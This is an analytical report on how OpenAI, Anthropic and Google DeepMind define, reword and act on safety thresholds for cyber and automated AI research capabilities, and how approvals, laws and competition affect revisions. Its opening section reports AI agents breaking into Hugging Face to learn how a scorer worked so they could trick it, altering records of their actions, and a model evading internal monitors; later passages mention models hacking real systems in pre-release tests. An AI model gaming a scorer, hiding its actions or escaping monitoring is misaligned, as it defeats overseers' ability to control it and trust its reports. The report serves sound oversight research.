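Outside investigators also gave a more troubling account of the break-in than OpenAI first did. In July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get solutions to their test. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and they altered records of their actions, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. By late August, OpenAI was also describing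 the agents' efforts to get past the scorer. An agent that hides what it did is harder to monitor than one that only takes a shortcut. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

In a test based on the incident, run without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted forbidden decoy systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that not observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Astra also reveals less in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company relies heavily on reading that reasoning, so its most important new safeguard could become less effective with later models.

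### Anthropic's restrictions without a cyber threshold

Anthropic restricted a model over cyber risk about five months before OpenAI released Astra, although Anthropic's policy didn't call for the restriction. Through version 3.4, the policy's table of capability thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, and version 3.0 removed the earlier mention of cyber operations.

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and limited who could use it. Circlo reports that OpenAI followed a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it offered only to vetted security professionals. It also reports that the US Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair had flagged Mythos as a potential risk. Anthropic also limited the later Mythos models, released in June, September and November, to vetted users. When OpenAI released Astra in stages, Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased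 rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the approach to Anthropic's handling of Mythos. The two companies' release practices had become similar, although their written rules were very different.

Anthropic published three new versions of its policy after it announced Mythos, but none added a cyber threshold. Counting from the announcement, its text lag was about eight months on December 5 and still growing. By contrast, its safeguard lag for the public was roughly zero, because it restricted access from the first day. Its detection lag can't be measured, because the policy has no cyber threshold for a model to reach.

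Because the row is missing, outsiders can't tell what level of hacking ability would make Anthropic restrict a model, or what evidence would justify lifting the restriction. In June, Anthropic released the model behind Mythos 5 to the public as Fable 5, with extra safeguards, but there was no published standard for cyber risk to compare that decision with. If competition made restricted releases more expensive, the company could drop them without changing its policy or explaining why.

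A threshold wouldn't necessarily have protected Anthropic from accidents during testing. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a written rule about Critical models, but both companies failed to contain models they were still testing for danger.

### Google DeepMind's early warning

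Google DeepMind's framework has included cyber thresholds since its first version, in May 2024. Under version 3.0, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional harm. This is closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical one, because a model can reach it by helping attackers, without having to work alone.

In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its early-warning level for cyberattack capabilities, but not the threshold itself. It reported the same of Gemini 3 Pro that November.

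| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold in the text | Since December 18, 2023 | None up to version 3.4 | Since May 17, 2024 |
| Determinations | High, February 2026; may be Critical, August 6; Critical, September 1 | None | Early warning only, 2025 |
| Text lag | −962 days for the Critical threshold | About 8 months on December 5, 2026, and growing | About −1 year, to the early warning |
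| Limits on public access | Vetted users only for GPT-5.4-Cyber, April 2026; restricted cyber access from Astra's release | Restricted access from Mythos's announcement | No threshold determination to trigger them |

After the Gemini 2.5 Pro alert, Google DeepMind said it would test more often and speed up its work on cyber safeguards. It still believed its model was below the threshold when it said this. OpenAI could have written down its requirements for a Critical model at the same stage.

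## Automated AI research: a threshold reworded as models approached it

Anthropic's policy has had a threshold for automated AI research since October 2024, though it has none for cyberattacks. The company reworded the threshold four times and declared it met on November 10, 2026. Two of the rewordings took effect within about two weeks of evidence that Anthropic's models were getting close to the threshold.

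A model that speeds up AI research is dangerous indirectly, because it brings every other dangerous ability closer and leaves less time to prepare for each. Anthropic made this argument in 2024, warning that such models could improve AI faster than the company could evaluate the new risks.

### Five wordings in less than two years

| Version | In force from | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|---|
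| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Lower level: AI that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Upper level: two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | AI that can replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or progress at twice the rate expected without AI's help |
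| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) required ASL-3 security at the lower of the two levels, along with a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. At the upper level, it required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop governments from stealing the model.

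Anthropic set the upper level at two years' typical growth in effective compute within a single year, or roughly a 1,000-fold increase. It estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold a year, and improvements made after the main training a further 3-fold, though this last figure was an informal guess. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold growth a year, or about 1,200-fold over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

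Version 2.1 also let Anthropic treat a model as safely below both levels if it couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so this shortcut probably no longer worked by then.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the lower level and reduced the upper one to a single sentence about compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling overall progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic replied that it meant overall progress, and stated this explicitly in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). That version also added that the threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

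### What counts as doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic explains the current test with an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Two normal years would bring 81-fold growth (9 × 9), so progress has doubled in speed if that much growth happens in one year. Growth of 18-fold in a year, which is twice the normal factor, would fall far short.

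The same example shows why doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach 81, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly estimates 2.5 to 3 times the normal speed.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so working faster doesn't speed up discovery by the same factor. In the simple model Cotra uses, labor and experiments matter equally, and making discovery three times as fast with the same experiments takes nine times (3²) as much labor. Doubling researchers' productivity would make algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast. In Anthropic's example, that would speed up overall progress by only 21%.

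Cotra estimates that the labor speed-up needed today is around 10-fold, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She calls this figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labor and experiments matter equally. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold.

The July rewording added a second comparison. Let r be the current rate of progress, b the rate Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI, and f the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much. Version 3.1 required

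r ≥ 2b

and version 3.4 requires

r ≥ 2b and r ≥ 2f

Suppose the fastest past rate of progress was 10 points a year on some index, and the current rate is 13 with AI but would be 6 without it. AI has more than doubled the rate, so the company would meet the numerical part of the threshold in version 3.1. It would not meet the threshold in version 3.4, because 13 is only 1.3 times the old record.

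Both versions also require that automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. Version 3.1 added that continuing the trend "could" bring even greater acceleration, and version 3.4 requires this to seem likely.

### From "harder to rule out" to "met"

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the lower level of the 2025 wording, but said that the level was becoming harder to rule out. That day it also published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, which analyzed whether the model might secretly undermine its developers. Anthropic had promised such a report for every clearly more capable frontier model when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. The report was close to the written case that Anthropic would have needed at the lower level, so much of that safeguard was in place before it was required.

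In May, METR criticized the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February. One of METR's objections was that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, in August, described such a speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) used METR's disclosures to compare the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that was still below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

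METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That criticism is fair because "less than two", though accurate, could also describe 1.2, which is much further from the threshold of two. METR thought the models Anthropic had on July 15 might already have crossed the threshold. But most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they hadn't, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article about the determination (Zinner, 2026).

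METR published its review on November 5 together with a broader assessment of Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

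AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate was narrower, covering only well-specified tasks with clear answers. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

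Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of this, but the public figures had been moving in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an estimate of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9.

Anthropic's own statements changed quickly that autumn. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner compared three versions of its prospectus:

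- On October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward.
- On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened in the past, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, says that the model hasn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that it doesn't seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's research staff. The two documents are compatible because the policy allows the company to "observe or expect" a doubling. The system card covers a single model, while the other document covers where the company thinks its research is heading.

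Relying on expectations makes sense for this capability. A benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for the benchmark will always decide late. But forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic doesn't specify in its prospectus which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when, and METR had to leave out the forecasts it saw.

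The detection lag was 118 days if the models of July 15 had crossed the threshold. It was five days counting from METR's assessment. If the doubling is still to come, the determination preceded the crossing and the lag is negative, which is unusual. The text lag is −638 days because the first version of the threshold predates July 15 by that long, but the wording Anthropic applied in November had been in force for only a week by July 15.

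### What meeting the threshold requires

Anthropic doesn't have to pause when it meets the threshold. Under version 3.4, it lists planned safeguards, must get outside reviews under certain conditions, and makes two commitments that depend on its competitors.

Anthropic's planned safeguards include ambitious security research, tests of whether its models are aligned, and the automated jailbreak search it finished in October. The company also plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to check the records for threats, including threats from its own models. Its target for this is January 1, 2027. If it meets the target on that date, the safeguard lag will be 52 days counted from the determination, or 170 days counted from July 15.

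Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that it concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. In November, it concluded that the company had met the threshold but that Mythos 5.2 had not. On a narrow reading, that conclusion doesn't require any outside review until Anthropic says that a particular model qualifies. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027 and should show how Anthropic interprets the rule.

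METR provided some outside scrutiny, but it reviewed only the automated-research section, and Anthropic could redact nonpublic information from what METR published. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a full review of every section of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted that it hadn't.

The first competitor commitment applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Because the commitment covers models Anthropic "will imminently develop", it is the one most likely to be triggered by a forecast. But clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models is hard to get, so Anthropic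 could usually say that the condition isn't met.

The second commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match their overall level of protection, again delaying its own work if necessary.

At this threshold, Anthropic's nonbinding recommendations for the industry again include security close to RAND's Level 4, along with controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't bypass.

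In the November 10 filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and promised further reports. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models, which goes beyond what the threshold automatically requires.

### Did Anthropic move the goalposts?

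The February rewrite is the critics' best argument. Anthropic said on February 10 that the lower level was getting harder to rule out, and 14 days later it removed that level. Under the old rules, the level would have counted as crossed if Anthropic could not rule it out. Anthropic released much stronger models over the following months, so the level would probably have counted as crossed by the summer, well before the November determination.

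Crossing the lower level would have required little more of Anthropic, however. It already had ASL-3 security and was writing sabotage reports, and version 3.0 kept a separate threshold for sabotage by misaligned models, so it had no obvious need to escape the old requirement. But the public did lose an early warning. A determination in mid-2026 that a model could do an entry-level researcher's job would have been dated and easy to understand.

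The April rewording is easier to defend. If version 3.0 had meant researchers' productivity, Anthropic would probably have met the threshold by the spring or early summer. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If code quality hadn't changed, every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Anthropic had also published a staff survey suggesting that its Mythos model made employees four times as productive. But Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the survey, asking how it was worded and how long people spent answering.

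Version 3.0 referred to compressing "AI progress", so Anthropic's explanation is the more natural reading. It also fits the danger better, because productivity can double while overall progress speeds up only slightly.

In April, Anthropic also replaced the fixed 2018–2024 baseline with an estimate of what progress would be without AI. The fixed baseline could have produced a false alarm, because progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed during 2024, when AI was still doing little of the research. But outsiders can calculate a fixed baseline, whereas only Anthropic can estimate its own progress without AI, and even its staff can't observe it.

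The July rewording is the hardest to judge. It took effect a week before the date when METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed the threshold, and it can only make the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. It argued that if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same pace.

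The argument has a weakness, which follows from Cotra's point about easy ideas running out. As discoveries get harder, AI has to contribute more each year just to keep progress steady. A company could depend on AI for nearly all its research without ever meeting the July wording. Its staff might then understand much less of the work, even though the pace looked normal.

METR's November figures suggest that the rewording did not change the result. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.18 times as fast. AI has therefore sped up progress by a factor of 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6, which is below the threshold under either wording. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, overall progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old rate for AI to have doubled the pace.

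This calculation assumes that progress without AI would have stayed slightly above its old rate. Anthropic's August report gives some reason to doubt that. The company was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it believed its models had been key to sustaining the faster trends. If progress would have slowed sharply without the models, Anthropic may have met the numerical test in version 3.1 but not the one in version 3.4. The public evidence isn't good enough to settle this.

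Cotra, who hadn't seen the redacted evidence, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She mainly compared current progress with the past rate. Her conclusion is reasonable on that comparison, since 1.9 is close to two, but the policy also requires comparing current progress with what it would be without AI.

Anthropic's main defense is that the threshold has been hard to define, and METR's results support this. Even with eleven weeks of unusually good access, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. But if the main threshold is this hard to measure, Anthropic has a greater need for a simpler one that gives an earlier warning. Anthropic says in its policy that adding such thresholds may be sensible. The entry-level researcher test was one, and Anthropic could restore it without changing anything else.

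The safeguards a threshold triggers matter more than its wording. In 2025, Anthropic's policy called for protection against theft by governments once AI dramatically accelerated progress. By the time the company declared such an acceleration in November 2026, that protection had become a recommendation to the industry.

### The equivalent thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

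OpenAI's High threshold is close to the productivity test that Anthropic rejected, while its Critical threshold requires progress two and a half times as fast as Anthropic's doubling. A company progressing at 1.9 times its old rate would be far below Critical's speed threshold, but its researchers could easily be getting enough help from AI to meet the High threshold. In August 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5 to be below High.

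Google DeepMind also separates acceleration from automation. Version 3.0 of its framework has one level for models that have already sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate, and another for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a comparable cost. In November 2025, the company judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below both levels.

Anthropic's test has a clear advantage over the other two companies' tests of speed in that it allows a decision based on expected progress. OpenAI would have to wait until progress had run at five times the 2024 pace for three months, by which time 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace would already have happened. It could act sooner by using its test for a superhuman research scientist, but only if it had a reliable way to identify one.

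## Who must approve a change and what the law requires

Anthropic's board must approve every rewording of a threshold, and since 2025 several laws have set rules for how companies publish and review their frameworks. Board approval and legal rules could both slow a revision, though a legal deadline could also force one. Judging by the dates, formal approval seems to explain little of the delay. Deadlines strongly affected when companies first published frameworks, but had much less effect on when the leading companies revised them.

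### Who signs off on a new text

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board then approves the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

OpenAI can change its Preparedness Framework without a board vote. Under the 2025 version, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision afterwards.

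Updating the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's document for legal compliance, involves more steps. Several executives may propose an update, and the legal department decides which updates are necessary. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which is responsible for compliance in the European Union. Both receive them "for oversight", which may not mean they have to approve them.

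Google DeepMind discloses the least about its process. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review each updated version. The framework doesn't name these bodies or specify whether they can reject a change.

Determinations and safeguards usually need fewer approvals. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and the development or release plans that depend on it, then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already create.

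The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy. This may be the fastest way to change what the policy requires, because an interpretation needs no vote, version number or change log entry. For example, whether Anthropic's November finding on automated research requires an outside review depends on how the company interprets the phrase "highly capable".

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results, determines whether a model has reached a threshold and recommends safeguards. Leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying it. OpenAI also has a fast track for urgent risks. Google DeepMind can change its alert thresholds, which are set just below its Critical levels as a warning, without revising its framework. None of the three companies' texts requires a board vote before the company adds a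 safeguard.

### Does sign-off cause the delay?

Board approval does not seem to be the main obstacle to revision, since Anthropic needs it and still revises its framework far more often than OpenAI. Anthropic published four revisions in the 134 days after version 3.0, including two that each came only 27 days after the previous version. OpenAI's chief executive has been able to change the Preparedness Framework without a board vote since April 2025, but the text was still the same in mid-November 2026.

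OpenAI published its August conclusion that Astra might be Critical, along with new controls, within a day of reaching it. On September 28, it was still working on the framework text it had promised in August. Leadership has the final say on both safeguards and framework revisions, so a slow approval process can't easily explain why the revision took longer. The time probably went into working out the new rules and getting people to agree on them. Anthropic's version 3.0 took about a year, apparently for similar reasons.

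Outsiders see only the versions that a company publishes, so they wouldn't know if a board had rejected a draft or held one back for months. Anthropic may have prepared several of its 2026 revisions at the same time, in which case the 27-day intervals don't show how long each one took to approve.

Anthropic took prespecified tests out of its policy in 2024, partly so that the board wouldn't have to approve each new set. This is the best evidence that approval matters, though here the approval rule affected what the policy contained more than how fast it changed. Anything that needs frequent updating tends to end up in a document that can be changed without a vote, as Anthropic's Roadmap goals did.

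Outside review also takes time. When Anthropic commissions a review, it sends the Risk Report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, then asks for comments within 30 days. These steps can take up to 37 days, during which the time horizon of the best models grows by about 22% at METR's doubling time. The trust must also approve the choice of reviewers, which could add more time.

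For now, Anthropic can approve a report before the reviewers finish. It hopes to have the full review completed before the board and the trust consider the report, and says it may require this later. If it does, outside review would delay decisions but probably also improve them. It wouldn't delay revisions to the framework's text, because none of the three companies' frameworks requires an outside review of a new version.

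### What the laws require, and how quickly

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate" (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification".

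The 30 days start when the company changes its framework, so the rule limits how long a company can wait to publish a change, but not how long it can take to respond to a new capability. Anthropic's own rule is stricter, since it requires the company to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect.

Other parts of SB 53 require more frequent reporting. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it deploys a new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

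New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives an effective date of January 1, 2027, so the act was not yet in force on December 5. The amended text, the Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's yearly review and 30-day rule almost word for word. It is somewhat stricter in that developers must describe their practices "in detail" and a state office must agree to any alternative to the three-month schedule.

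The RAISE Act also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, the shortest of these deadlines. The incident has to involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. Discovering a dangerous capability in a test doesn't trigger the deadline.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement planned to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can comply by following the Code of Practice or in another way. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported that Google and OpenAI had agreed to the code and Meta had refused.

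Companies that sign the code must create a framework, implement it and keep it up to date. According to *Transparency, copyright, security*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, signatories must notify the EU's AI Office of the completed framework and reassess it at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy "has been or will be materially undermined".

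Of these rules, this one comes closest to linking a framework's review to what models can do. It requires the company to assess its framework, but the company may conclude that the text is fine. Google DeepMind's framework contains nearly the same rule without the words "or will be". If Google DeepMind expected next month's model to outgrow the framework, the code would call for a review now, while the framework's wording might let the company wait.

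Federal action has mostly opposed state regulation. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order didn't repeal the state laws. In August 2026, members of Congress were still trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). There seems to have been no federal deadline for revising a safety framework by then.

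The table's last column shows how much the best models' time horizon grows in the time each rule allows, assuming the horizon doubles every 131 days.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework review, California and New York | The calendar | 12 months | 6.9-fold |
| Framework assessment, EU code | The calendar, or signs that the framework is inadequate | 12 months or less | Up to 6.9-fold |
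| Summaries of internal risk, California and New York | The calendar | 3 months by default | 1.6-fold |
| Publishing a changed framework, California and New York | A material modification | 30 days | 1.2-fold |
| Incident report, New York | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | 1.02-fold |

Yearly reviews are infrequent compared with model releases. At the pace of Anthropic's Mythos releases in 2026, a company could release four leading models between reviews. OpenAI released Astra and then introduced GPT-6 Cyber 63 days later, on November 5.

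Under OpenAI's legal framework, the company decides every six months whether to update the EU risk report for its most capable models. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, which saves it from rewriting a report on a model it is about to replace. If a more capable model came out every two months, the exception would apply to about half of these decisions.

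### Do revisions follow the deadlines?

The Seoul commitments clearly affected when companies published their frameworks. In May 2024, companies promised to publish them by the AI summit in Paris the following February. Six of the twelve companies on METR's list published their first framework in February 2025, and Google DeepMind published version 2.0 that month. Their models differed widely in ability, so they can't all have published then because they had just reached the same capability. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline.

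Legal dates explain much less of the timing of revisions. Three could have caused revisions by now: August 2, 2025, when the EU rules took effect; January 1, 2026, when SB 53 took effect; and August 2, 2026, the planned start of EU enforcement. About 57% of days from March 2025 through November 2026 fell within 60 days of one of these dates. If revisions were unrelated to the law, we would expect about six of the eleven known versions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in that period to fall within 60 days of one. Only three did: Anthropic's 3.0 and 3.4, and Google DeepMind's 3.0.

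With so few revisions, the shortfall could easily be chance, and the result depends on the 60-day limit. The count excludes OpenAI's legal framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, because it came out 66 days before the planned start of EU enforcement. With a 70-day limit, five of the eleven would count, still fewer than the seven expected by chance. The count also excludes the separate document Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53, which the law presumably prompted.

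Anthropic's revisions from April to July 2026 don't look like a response to the law. In its change log, Anthropic gives other reasons, mainly unclear wording, changes to thresholds and new powers for the trust. Version 3.4's duty to disclose redactions resembles a requirement in SB 53, but Anthropic was already disclosing them. Version 3.0 came out 54 days after SB 53 took effect, but Anthropic had probably started work on it before the governor signed the law.

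The law may well have influenced some of what Google DeepMind wrote in version 3.1 of its framework, even though the revision came 106 days after the nearest legal date. The company added a description of its internal governance and more detail on how it manages risk, both of which SB 53 requires a framework to cover. It also added earlier capability levels and raised its security standard, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets particular levels or standards.

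### Does the law make revision slower?

A legal duty could discourage revisions by making each one more expensive. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes and bars it from making materially misleading statements about its compliance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law sets the limit at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and explicitly covers a company that fails to follow its own framework.

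New York's penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so even a $3 million fine would be less than 0.6% of revenue. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more. Both risks give a company a reason to promise less in a document that a state can enforce.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both dealt with this by separating their legal documents from their voluntary policies. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on the most important measures "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves the legal definitions to Anthropic's compliance documents. OpenAI did the same in May 2026, when it published its legal framework alongside the Preparedness Framework.

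Keeping legal requirements out of Anthropic's voluntary policy seems to have kept it easy to revise. The company published five versions of the policy in the first 188 days after SB 53 took effect, compared with three in 2024 and 2025 combined. If the law made revisions harder, the effect was too small to prevent this. OpenAI could also change its voluntary text without going through its legal department's process, but it left the text unchanged, so keeping the law out of a policy doesn't guarantee quick revisions.

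The legal duties may not cover the document that matters most. The Preparedness Framework contains OpenAI's rules for a Critical model still in training, but OpenAI names a different document as its framework under SB 53. If the duty to explain changes applies only to that document, OpenAI could rewrite its rules for Critical models without giving reasons within 30 days, unless the rewrite also led to a material change in the SB 53 framework. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both documents.

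The law has probably sped up at least one change. OpenAI's legal framework added tiers for loss of control and a section on manipulation, while the yearly review of the Preparedness Framework had produced no new version. OpenAI would presumably have addressed loss of control eventually, but the legal requirements gave it a reason to put something in writing in May.

California could also get a faster deadline under its existing law. SB 53 requires each framework to describe any criteria that trigger an update, but lets the company choose them. OpenAI lists changes in model capabilities and industry incidents among the factors its legal department considers, but specifies no number or deadline. A company could instead promise to revise its framework within 60 days of concluding that a model may have reached a threshold. Because SB 53 requires companies to comply with their frameworks, the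 state could then enforce that promise, so a cautious legal department would have good reason to leave it out.

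## Competition, revenue and the decision to hold a model back

Competition, as well as legal caution, gives AI companies a reason to promise less. A company that tests for longer, blocks more requests or postpones a launch may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that some former Anthropic employees say intense competition with OpenAI has strained the company's commitment to putting safety before speed.

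Competition can lengthen the detection lag if a company sets a launch date and leaves its testers whatever time remains, because hurried testing tends to miss abilities. It also gives executives a reason to read an ambiguous result as "below the threshold". It can lengthen the safeguard lag too, if the engineers who could build safeguards are busy with the next model.

Revisions to a safety framework can come late or early relative to advances in capability. A company has little commercial reason to hurry a stricter rule but a strong one to loosen an expensive rule just before it would apply, so a fast revision may be a bad sign.

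Competition can also speed up the response, because companies copy each other's safeguards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies later built biology classifiers like the ones it uses. In the fastest case, Amodei announced on September 12, 2026, that independent evaluators would work permanently inside Anthropic, and less than a day later Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

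Amodei calls this effect a "Race to the Top" and describes hiring as one way it works. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of its importance. Copying also probably works best for cheap practices, such as letting evaluators into the building, which costs far less than delaying a model.

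### What the frameworks say about rivals

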